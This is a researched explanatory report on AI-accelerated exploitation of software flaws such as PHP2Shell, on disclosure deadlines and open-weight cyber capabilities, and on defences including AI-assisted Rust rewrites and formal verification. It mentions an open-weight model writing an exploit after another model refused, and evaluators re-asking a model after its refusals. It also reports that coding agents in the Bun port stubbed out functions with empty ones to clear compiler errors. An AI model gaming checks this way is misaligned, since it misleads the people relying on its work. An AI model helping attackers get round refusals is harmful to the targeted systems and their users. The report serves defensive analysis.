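Around 70% of websites use PHP, including every site that runs on WordPress. In 2026 security researchers audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web. One appears to be the flaw that Calif found with GPT-5.6 Sol and Wiz found independently. Both flaws are use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and they affect every version since PHP 5.4, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026). An attacker could use the pair, known as PHP2Shell, to run code on a server without logging in.

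PHP's developers prepared the fix privately and scheduled it for October 21 at 14:00 UTC, but word got out first. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, a running collection of reports, quotes bloggers who had heard that exploits were already circulating. As stopgaps, one suggested turning off a feature that tracks the progress of uploads and blocking some kinds of upload. A PHP developer replied that the only real remedy was to update, which nobody could do yet. Attackers could also learn from the stopgaps which feature to examine. Tsai also quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which reported that some websites went into maintenance mode on October 21, possibly as a precaution. Warnings had advised owners to consider taking their sites offline until they could update.

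Much of what is known about the attacks comes from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers put online to record what intruders try. The times below come from Amazon's statement (quoted by Tsai), OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

| Time (UTC where given) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | An exploit attempt reaches one of Amazon's decoys |
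| October 20, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive their first request resembling an exploit |
| October 21, about 02:00 | Date of the earliest of several trial exploits that Amazon found |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |
| October 21, 16:21 | OffSeq sees the first attack on the upload-progress feature |
| October 26, morning | A Delft laboratory records more than 5,100 requests in one hour, the most so far |

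Somebody therefore knew about the flaws at least four days before the fix, but it is less clear whether this helped them. Amazon couldn't tell whether the early attempts would have worked on a real server, and OffSeq's decoys are too simple for anyone to exploit.

Attacks increased after the release. By the morning of October 26 the Delft laboratory had counted more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, and 171 of those addresses had gone beyond probing to sending code. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on his own decoys, which he had set up to make the attack easy. But nobody had reported mass exploitation. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell because it could not confirm how the intruders had got in.

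One explanation, which Tsai attributes to the computer scientist Steve Bagley, is that the attack has to reach the same "slot" on the server more than once. This is feasible on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. A better exploit might overcome this. SC Media UK reports that Trail of Bits had one, which its chief executive said worked on standard servers under load and gave full control of the machine. Trail of Bits did not publish it. Websites may have escaped partly because the people with the best exploits kept them private.

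On October 25 the security company Dream found traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in a network affiliated with the US government. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw in the operating system's kernel to raise their privileges. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, instead reports a count of 24 firewalls, after attacks on targets in four countries.

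In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins can't settle this, because a successful emergency response would also have kept the number small. The hosting company DreamHost, for example, had updated its entire network within about a day of the release.

Other owners were slower, or could not update at all. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. According to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, versions 8.1 and older get no official release with the fix, although OffSeq lists source-code fixes for three of them. Censys, which scans the whole internet, counts a server as patched when the version it reports changes from a vulnerable one to a fixed one.

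Version numbers do not reliably show whether a machine has the fix, however. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026), a tutorial for administrators, points out that a fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 machine still reports PHP 8.3.6, while the first official release in that series with the fix is 8.3.36. Ubuntu adds security fixes to the old version and keeps the old number, so a scan that relied on the number alone would count such a machine as vulnerable. A scan could also count a vulnerable machine as fixed, for instance if an administrator installed the update but forgot to restart the server.

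### How little an attacker needs to know

In August an open-source maintainer found that a rough idea of a flaw could be enough for an AI agent to locate it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. A visitor could use a specially written address to read files outside the folder the server was meant to share. Somebody had found the flaw with Claude Fable, and Madhavapeddy received the report privately through the trading firm Jane Street.

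Before studying the details, he asked an agent to look for problems in the way the affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused because he was not part of Project Glasswing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), found several related flaws. His agent also wrote a working exploit in under a minute. He then posted the fix publicly for other programmers to review, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, his own website began to receive requests that attempted the same attack.

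Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs watch public code for fixes. He may be right, but bots try tricks with file paths on websites all the time, so the requests might have come even if no bot had seen the fix. The agent's success is harder to dismiss. It had more than a rumor to go on, because he told it which code to search and what kind of mistake to look for, but a mailing list discussion could easily reveal both.

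He also cites an older experiment in which Fang and colleagues measured how much a hint helps. They tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 (87%) when given the published description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. Current models need less help to find flaws, but a hint still saves them from searching millions of lines of code.

Sometimes attackers can read a fix that users can't yet install. Programmers usually fix the main code first, then copy the fix into each release they still support, which is called backporting. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security looked for projects whose programmers had forgotten to backport a fix. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he said his results were "in the thousands", including serious flaws in well-known projects. These cases are easy to find because the public note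 attached to a fix often cites a security advisory's number, which anyone can search for.

Nisimi thinks the maintainers generally know they are fixing a vulnerability. But small teams put their time into new features, and either never automate backporting or have automation that doesn't work properly. A user who installs every update the day it comes out is still vulnerable to these flaws. Maintainers could run the same search on their own projects.

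Slow assignment of CVE numbers adds to the delay. *28th August 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. His project received about 20 security reports through the code-hosting site GitHub in its first ten years and over 40 in one month of 2026, and about three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign a CVE number within two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so he has to release fixes before the number arrives. A company that relies on CVE numbers to decide what to install may overlook these fixes.

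### How soon attacks begin

Google's annual *M-Trends* report, which Madhavapeddy cites, put the mean time to exploit at −7 days in 2026, meaning that exploitation came on average a week before the fix. The mean was around 63 days in 2018–19 and fell below zero in 2024.

This doesn't mean that attackers usually strike before the fix, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the mean down a long way. Suppose that attackers start exploiting nine flaws 5 days after the fix, and a tenth 115 days before it:

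(9 × 5 − 115) / 10 = −7 days

Nine of the ten owners in this example could have protected themselves by installing the fix within five days. The mean also covers only exploited flaws, which are a small minority of all flaws.

Attackers sometimes try to exploit a flaw within a day of its announcement. They first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, 9 hours after its makers published an advisory, although nobody had published an exploit. They took 20 hours to try one of the LangFlow flaws. However, the first recorded attack on Heartbleed came less than 22 hours after its announcement in 2014, so attackers could move this fast long before AI helped them. AI probably matters more for flaws that are less famous than Heartbleed or harder to exploit.

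It is harder to measure how long owners take to install fixes. Scanners can reach only machines that face the internet, and often detect only a version number. Kopriva (2025), in *How quickly do we patch?*, called the question complex even when limited to internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers already exploit. About 3% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable to Heartbleed after almost two months.

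The starting time of attacks matters so much because the share of vulnerable machines shrinks as the fix is installed. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the fix every 14 days, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/14).

| Attacks begin | Machines still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 63 days after the fix | 4% |
| 14 days after | 50% |
| 1 day after | 95% |

Owners who update at this pace were fairly safe when attackers needed two months, but almost all of them are exposed if attackers need only a day. To bring the share still exposed back down to 4%, the number of machines without the fix would have to halve about every five hours.

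### The defenders' head start

Anthropic and OpenAI offer their best tools for finding and exploiting flaws only to organisations they have vetted. This gives defenders a head start, but even the richest companies have trouble using it. A ProPublica story republished by Techdirt describes a May 2026 meeting at Microsoft where a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" because Claude Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than they could fix them. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents.

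The head start ends when an open-weight model catches up, because its developer cannot control who uses it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates how long this takes. It compares models on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out how a compiled program functions, and on simulated networks that the models must break into step by step. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On the simulated networks it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

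AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it had only a few of them. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the intruder. Refusals were hardly an obstacle in these tests, because AISI asked again a few times when DeepSeek V4 Pro declined a task. A long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek got less far.

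Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If the same lag applied, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in ability it had seen.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, caught up faster at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The company introduced it in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its scores on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in source code and trigger them, and ExploitBench, which tests whether it can attack hardened software.

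| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

In a six-hour test on a third benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit-writing tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. This pattern favors defenders, who need to find flaws but not turn them into working attacks. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws it found in 269 open-source projects.

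The advantage may not last. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and its successor more than doubled that score within about two months. Z.ai did not aim for this gain, which came as it trained the model to find flaws. Some attacks also don't require the skill that ExploitBench tests, as the one-minute exploit for cohttp shows. However, American and British government testers found in July that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, could not run code of its choice in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best restricted models did so in 20 on average.

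Defenders with a head start of four to seven months have to find a flaw, repair it and install the fix in that time. Suppose the head start lasts 120 days, and finding and checking a flaw takes two weeks. If the software's makers then use the full 90 days they traditionally get before publication, users have 16 days left to install the fix, or 76 if the makers need only 30. These figures apply to attackers who rely on open-weight models. A state with its own strong model might need no time to catch up.

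### How long to keep a flaw secret

Anthropic will shorten its deadlines for flaws that it reports from January 1, 2027.

| Step | Until then | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high or critical flaw | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Outside coordinator called in if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details | 45 days after the fix | 30 days |

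Anthropic argues that the old deadlines assumed that repairs would happen at human speed and that others were unlikely to find the same flaws. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure, for flaws that can't be repaired without changing a technical standard, and for findings that no human has reviewed. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic's deadline remains seven days.

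Whether a shorter disclosure deadline helps depends on how likely somebody else is to find the flaw and how quickly the software's makers can fix it. In RAND's older data, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days was 0.9%, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference. If the rate were 50% a year, the chance would be about 16% in 90 days and 5% or 6% in 30. Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would then avoid secret rediscovery for about one flaw in ten. But if it caused more than one flaw in ten to become public without a fix, it would probably do more harm than good, because everybody would learn of those flaws at once.

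That is a real danger because many maintainers already miss the 90-day deadline. Anthropic has not always enforced the deadline. In November it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were past their deadline and still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days before publication.

Anthropic waits before publishing technical details to give users time to install a fix. If attackers can work out the details from the fix itself, this wait gives users less time than it used to.

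Josh Bressers, who hosts an open-source security podcast, would drop secrecy for many flaws. In *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026), he praises curl's decision to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public. During a period of secrecy, or embargo, maintainers can't store and test code with their normal public tools or ask volunteers to review the fix. They also have to keep track of who knows about which flaw. He argues that this was tolerable for a few hundred flaws a year, but researchers now publish a few hundred a day. He admits that he is speculating about the results, and that a critical flaw left in public view for months might help attackers.

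The hacker Space Rogue, who works for the security company Semgrep, defends embargoes. He describes them as agreements that let defenders prepare before criminals learn of a flaw, though he accepts that they often work badly. In November 2026, Semgrep was preparing protections for a serious flaw when other firms published it about six hours before the fix. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, blames their wish for publicity.

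Both can be right, because they have different flaws in mind. For a minor flaw in curl, secrecy takes more work than it is worth. For PHP2Shell, immediate publication would have exposed most of the web with no fix available, so an embargo was probably better even though it leaked. The leak is still a reason to keep such embargoes short and tell few people. Madhavapeddy goes further and thinks embargoes no longer give maintainers extra time. A reader's summary under Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists Madhavapeddy's proposals as writing fixes in private, releasing new versions continuously, and "virtual patching", in which a network filter blocks known attacks before they reach the vulnerable program.

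### The case for automatic updates

Since attackers can start attacking within hours of a fix, people who install updates by hand will often be too late. Automatic updates don't depend on the owner noticing the fix and finding time to install it. Madhavapeddy points to Google's Chrome browser, which is built to receive frequent small updates so that fixes reach users quickly. DreamHost's response to PHP2Shell had a similar effect, because it updated the servers for all its customers, including those who had never heard of the flaw.

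Many owners have reasons to refuse updates. An update may break something they depend on, and a faulty one sent to everybody could disable many machines at once. Some old devices never receive fixes. Owners who insist on testing updates first can still install the most urgent ones sooner. Bressers cites a directive from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that recommends choosing these by actual risk instead of general severity. This reduces the work but requires knowing which flaws attackers will use.

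Libraries are harder to update automatically than finished programs such as Chrome. Madhavapeddy can release a new version of cohttp, but he doesn't control the websites built with it. Their developers have to rebuild their own programs with the new version and put them online before the fix protects anyone.

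## Rewriting old code in memory-safe languages

Translating a program into a memory-safe language can remove most of its memory errors at once, including those nobody has found yet, whereas a patch removes one known flaw. The program's owners would then need fewer emergency updates.

### Use-after-free errors and Rust

A program asks for memory when it needs some and gives it back when it has finished. In C, the programmer decides when to do this. A use-after-free error, like the two behind PHP2Shell, happens when the program gives memory back and then uses it anyway:

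```
char *name = malloc(16);    // reserve 16 bytes
strcpy(name, "alice");
free(name);                 // give them back
...                         // other code may now reuse those bytes
printf("%s", name);         // this line still reads them
```

By the time the last line runs, another part of the program may have stored something else in those bytes. If an attacker can choose the new data, the program will use it as if it were the original. If the freed memory held the address of code to run next, the attacker may be able to take over the program.

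The same mistake in Rust looks like this:

```
let name = String::from("alice");
drop(name);                 // gives the memory back
println!("{}", name);       // the compiler rejects this line
```

Every piece of data in Rust has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes away. Here `drop` takes ownership of the text and frees it, so `name` no longer owns anything. The compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, detects this and reports an error instead of building the program.

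Other code can borrow data without owning it, on two conditions. The reference can't outlast the data, and while one part of the program can change the data, no other part may hold a reference to it. The second condition prevents a common mistake. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an example from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Bun kept network streams in a table, and a user's code could make the table rearrange itself in memory while Bun still held pointers to the old positions.

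Rust checks most array accesses while the program runs, and stops the program if it tries to read or write past the end of an array. With these checks, Heartbleed would probably have crashed servers instead of leaking their passwords.

Rust's compiler can't check everything. Programs sometimes have to control hardware directly or call a library written in C, and programmers put such code in blocks marked "unsafe". In these blocks, programmers can use raw pointers, as in C, but have to make sure themselves that the pointers are valid. Most of Rust's other checks still apply, and because the blocks are marked, reviewers know where to look for memory errors. But a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses.

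### Where the 70% figure comes from

The estimate that memory errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code comes from a few very large projects. Microsoft said in 2019 that memory errors made up about 70% of the flaws it assigned CVE numbers each year. Google's Chrome developers found a similar share among the browser's serious security bugs. The Android Open Source Project's documentation cites both figures. According to ITPro's *DARPA wants to accelerate translation of C code to Rust*, the advocacy group Consumer Reports put the share at up to 70% for browsers and operating-system kernels. Bradley and Sastry apply the figure to all vulnerabilities in C and C++ code in their main text, but only to critical ones in a footnote.

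The 70% is therefore a share of the flaws found and reported in big, heavily attacked programs, not of attacks or of the flaws in all software, much of which is already written in memory-safe languages. Fuzzers also detect memory errors more easily than logic errors, which may push the figure up. However, the security company ThreatDown says memory errors are usually more severe than other flaws and more likely to attract attackers.

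### Android's record

Memory errors made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone operating system, in 2019. Their share fell to 24% over six years, then below 20% for the first time in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). The number of memory errors also fell each year after 2019, according to ThreatDown, so the share did not fall just because other kinds of flaw became more common.

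Google left most of Android's old C and C++ code in place and wrote more and more of the new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. In the first three quarters of 2025, Android's own developers added slightly more Rust than C++.

Android now contains about 5 million lines of Rust. Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in them, an overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++. But even if researchers found 50 more memory errors in the Rust code, its rate would still be about 100 times lower.

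These figures also suggest that unsafe blocks are less dangerous than they sound. About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they should have produced about 200 memory vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep isn't sure why they haven't, but suggests that programmers keep such blocks small and review them with extra care.

Flaws also become rarer as code ages, because people find and fix them. Google's security team reported in 2024 that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. This corresponds to a half-life of 1.7 to 2.8 years, which is consistent with the 2.5 years Rescorla estimated from much cruder data.

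So writing new code in a memory-safe language may do more good than translating old code. Suppose new C++ has 1,000 memory flaws per million lines, of which between 135 and 294 are left after five years. Writing the next million lines in Rust avoids almost all of the 1,000, whereas translating a million five-year-old lines removes 294 at most. Someone has to write the new code anyway, so using Rust adds little or no extra work. Google found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that programmers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size.

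This strategy suits Android, which grows quickly. It takes much longer to affect a project with a lot of old code. Linux 7.3 has 31 million lines, and only 0.39% of them are Rust, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). The strategy does nothing for a library that hardly anyone works on, because there is no new code to write in Rust. The half-life of vulnerabilities also depends on who is searching for them. Mythos Preview found flaws in Firefox that had survived for 15 or 20 years, so old code may contain more flaws than past discoveries suggest. Since 2025, AI has also made translating old code much cheaper.

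### The Great Refactor

In August 2025, Bradley and Sastry published the Great Refactor, a proposal for a temporary nonprofit to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030 for about $100 million. The nonprofit would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers but enough tests to check a translation, especially those that read files or handle network traffic.

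Their budget is $98 million over five years, of which about $70 million would pay 43 people. Only 15 of them are Rust engineers who would check translations. Each would be responsible for 1.3 million lines a year, or more than 5,000 every working day, so most of the checking would have to be automated. The budget allows $5 million for AI. Bun's developers spent about 31 cents per line on AI in 2026. At that price, 100 million lines would cost $31 million, though AI may become cheaper before 2030.

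Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save $2 billion. They assume that an attack costs $4.8 million on average, that a fix costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws and that 70% of flaws are memory errors. The sum also needs the number of flaws, which they don't give. It works out if there is about one flaw per 1,000 lines, or 100,000 in total, of which 70,000 are memory errors:

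70,000 × (0.5% × $4.8 million + $3,000) = 70,000 × $27,000 = $1.89 billion

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Changed input | Estimated savings |
|---|---|
| None | $1.89 billion |
| Fixes cost nothing | $1.68 billion |
| 50% of flaws are memory errors, not 70% | $1.35 billion |
| Attackers exploit 0.1% of flaws, not 0.5% | $546 million |
| One flaw per 10,000 lines, not per 1,000 | $189 million |

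The result depends most on two of the four stated inputs, the share of flaws that attackers exploit and the cost of an attack. The estimate multiplies them together, and that product accounts for 89% of the total. Both are very uncertain. The 0.5% share is close to the known exploitation rate for published flaws, but it may be too high here because most of the 70,000 flaws are undiscovered, and attackers can't exploit a flaw that nobody ever finds. The estimate may also be too low because it counts one attack per exploited flaw, although a flaw like the one behind EternalBlue can lead to thousands of attacks.

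The unstated number of flaws matters just as much, because the estimated savings are proportional to it. One flaw per 1,000 lines is in line with Android's historical figure, but people have already fixed many of the flaws in old code. If the libraries have 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws than new code, the savings fall to between $255 million and $556 million. That is still more than the project would cost if most users switch to the translated libraries.

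Nobody appears to have funded the Great Refactor. IFP, the Washington think tank that published the proposal, still lists it among projects that "need people to build them". Others have started on parts of the work. Google has used AI to translate giflib, a C library for reading GIF images. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is funding a three-year doctoral project to translate hundreds of thousands of lines of C into Rust automatically (Rudra, 2026, *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*).

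### How to translate C and check the result

Programs that translate C into Rust mechanically have existed for years. The best known, c2rust, reproduces the C almost line by line, and most of what it produces is unsafe Rust. kirancodes.me, a programming blog, illustrates the problem with a C function that swaps two numbers:

```
void swap(int *a, int *b)
```

The C code doesn't specify how long the two numbers will stay in memory, or whether `a` and `b` might point to the same one. Rust's ownership rules depend on both facts. Since c2rust can't infer them, it uses raw pointers and marks the whole function unsafe. The resulting Rust program has much the same memory errors as the original.

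A language model can often infer from the rest of the program what the programmer meant, but it may also invent things or produce code that doesn't compile. DARPA's TRACTOR program, short for Translating All C to Rust, therefore pays several teams to combine AI with older methods. Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) reports that researchers at four universities received $5 million. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes two tools that the software company and its partners are building, one to translate the code and another to check that the result is equivalent to the original. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* presents a free tool that uses a language model to translate the code but not to choose the overall strategy. The tool aims first for safe, correct code, on the grounds that people can more easily tidy up safe code later.

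The simplest way to check a translation is to run the old program's tests on the new one. If there are too few tests, programmers can use differential fuzzing, which runs both versions on the same huge set of generated inputs and reports any difference in the outputs. Google used it on giflib. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version ran about as fast as the C, but that the translation still needed human supervision. Both checks cover only the inputs that were tried, and showing that the two versions match on every input would take a mathematical proof.

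### The port of Bun

The largest well-documented translation by AI is the port of Bun from Zig to Rust in May 2026. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun's developers already ran every test with a sanitizer and fuzzed the program continuously, but they kept finding memory errors. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the port. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so the account of the port comes from people with an interest in the model's success.

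Sumner ported 535,496 lines in 11 days:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data in the program had to stay in memory.
2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time worked on the rest. Two others reviewed each agent's code. They saw only the changes, without the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
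4. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. At first some of them just replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed the instructions.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests, which didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

Sumner accepted the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers would have needed a year to do the work, and that nobody would have done it without AI.

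The reviewing agents caught some mistakes that the compiler couldn't. In one case, the new code called a C library to close a connection. The library does this a moment later, after Rust has freed the memory, so the translation contained a use-after-free error. The compiler accepted the code because it can't check what a C library will do. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are in unsafe blocks, and many of these deal with C and C++ libraries that Bun will keep using.

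By July, Bun's developers knew of 19 things that the port had broken and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved assertions, which check that something is true while a program runs. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but Rust has a kind of assertion that is left out of the released version, along with any code inside it. An agent translated one into the other, so the released program lost a step needed for reloading changed files, though the version developers tested still had it.

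In another case, the agents copied an error from the Zig code that could have made Bun write past the end of an array. In Rust, the error crashed the program instead, which is annoying for users but much safer than corrupting memory. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version.

Nineteen problems is a small number for a program of this size, although it includes only those that somebody noticed in the first eight weeks. The result would be hard to repeat everywhere. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that, besides money, such a port needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely thorough set of tests. Bun's tests make more than a million separate checks. A neglected library may have neither the engineer nor the tests, and the Great Refactor would have to translate the equivalent of 187 Buns.

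### Objections to rewriting

People come to rely on undocumented behavior, and a translation can lose it without failing a test. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, told ReversingLabs that AI lacks the context of large old systems, and recommended that experts review any wholesale translation before it is used. Differential fuzzing helps catch lost behavior, but it is hard to apply to a program whose output depends on timing or on other machines. A faithful translation also keeps the old program's logic errors, so programmers have to decide which old behavior to keep and which to fix.

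A rewrite can also introduce new logic errors. Ubuntu's developers replaced the basic Linux commands with Rust versions from a project called uutils, and auditors from the security firm Zellic found 113 problems in them, which led to 44 CVEs, according to Botmonster Tech. None was a memory error. Several were races, in which the program checks a file's location and an attacker swaps the file before the program acts on it. The Rust version of `rm`, which deletes files, could bypass the safeguard against erasing the whole system. Ubuntu kept the old versions of three commands until version 26.10. The uutils programmers wrote their commands from scratch instead of having AI translate the originals, so a closer translation might have avoided some of these mistakes.

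Linus Torvalds raised the same objection about the Linux kernel in 2026, saying that Rust fixes some easy mistakes but not logic errors. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, thinks Rust would have caught about 80% of the kernel's past CVEs. Both may be right, because most of the kernel's flaws are small mistakes in C, while those that were recently in the news were logic errors.

Rewriting a program from scratch loses the benefit of years of debugging. People had spent decades finding logic errors in the old Linux commands, and they had to start again with the Rust versions. Rewriting is therefore most worthwhile where memory errors are likely and outsiders can easily reach them. Chrome's developers, for example, have replaced the code that reads PNG images and web fonts with Rust versions. There is less reason to rewrite a command that rarely handles data from strangers.

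Somebody also has to maintain the new code, and far fewer programmers know Rust than C or C++. A volunteer who has looked after a C library for 20 years may not want to learn a new language, and could end up responsible for code they can't read. Bradley and Sastry set aside $10 million in grants for maintainers and want to involve them from the start. In August 2026 the Rust Foundation (2026) announced $350,000 for maintainers, but only those who work on Rust itself and its tools. Sumner avoided the problem by keeping the structure of the Zig code, so that anyone who understood the old version could follow the new one. AI can also explain and edit Rust for a maintainer who is still learning it, but the maintainer then has to rely on the AI's judgement.

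Finally, users may never switch. If somebody publishes a Rust copy of a C library as a separate project, thousands of programs will go on using the original. People switch more readily when the change comes with an update they would install anyway. Ubuntu's users got the Rust commands with a new release, and hardly anyone noticed when Anthropic moved its Claude Code tool to the Rust version of Bun in June. So a translation protects far more people if the original project's maintainers agree to adopt it. Users who never install updates will keep the old code either way.

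### Cheaper ways to limit memory errors

Some compilers can make C itself memory-safe. Fil-C, for example, adds information to every pointer about the memory it may access, and stops the program if it uses the pointer to access any other memory. Programmers have to recompile their program and perhaps change a few lines, but they don't have to translate it into another language. Some programs run up to about four times slower, which may be acceptable for a small tool but not for a busy server or a phone.

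CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, moves such checks into the processor. Each pointer carries limits on the memory it can reach, and the chip blocks any access outside them. This slows programs much less, but it protects only people who buy new chips and run software rebuilt for them. Replacing the world's processors would take far longer than replacing most of its software.

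CHERI and Fil-C leave the faulty code in place, and an attacker may still be able to crash the program. Rust can prevent many such crashes because its compiler finds use-after-free errors before release, though a failed length check also stops a Rust program.

Defenders can also limit the damage from memory errors. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, places forbidden areas around large blocks of memory, which would have made the overflow in CrabbyAVIF impossible to exploit. Sandboxes help too. When Anthropic had Claude write exploits for Firefox, the few that succeeded worked only in a test version without the browser's sandbox. However, sandboxes have flaws too, and attackers sometimes escape them.

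The easiest measure may be to remove or restrict code that outsiders don't need to reach. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that this protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. For example, if OpenSSL had left heartbeats off by default, ordinary websites would have been safe from Heartbleed during the two years before it was discovered.

*Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Rohlf's team at Anthropic had Claude examine more than 5 million lines of code in 25 open-source projects, where it flagged 493 issues. Eleven of the projects require users to log in, and all eleven expose some code to people who haven't logged in. Claude counted 93 places where this exposure was unnecessary. It also found 94 pairs of settings in which one silently switched off a protection that the other was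 meant to provide. In one pair, whose conflict was 21 years old, the first setting made a server accept only clients with a certificate. The second was supposed only to delay the certificate check, but changing it made the server let everyone in. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the work also led to fixes in OpenSSH.

The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works". It also deals with problems that Rust can't, such as conflicting settings, which are a logic error in any language. But developers can't always tell which features people use, and switching off the wrong one breaks somebody's system. Some code also has to stay exposed. A web server must read requests from strangers, so the code that reads them still has to be correct.

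## Proving that code is correct

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the requests that strangers might send to a web server. Formal verification covers all of them with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program does what it should.

### How a proof excludes an attack

Formal verification starts with a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Somebody then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. A proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Coq (now called Rocq) contains a small checker that accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Users have to trust the checker, but not whoever wrote the proof.

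Take a function that copies *n* bytes from one area of memory to another:

```
copy(source, source_size, target, target_size, n)
  requires: n ≤ source_size, n ≤ target_size,
            and the two areas do not overlap
  ensures:  the first n bytes of target equal the first n of source,
            and nothing else in the two areas has changed

  i = 0
  while i < n:
      target[i] = source[i]
      i = i + 1
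```

The "requires" lines are the precondition, which any code that calls the function must guarantee. The "ensures" lines are the postcondition, which the function guarantees in return. The proof depends on a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop: *i* is between 0 and *n*, and the first *i* bytes of the target match the source.

1. At the start *i* is 0, so there is nothing to match yet.
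2. If the loop runs again, *i* is less than *n*. By the precondition, *n* is no larger than either area, so position *i* lies inside both. The program copies one more byte correctly and adds 1 to *i*, which is still at most *n*.
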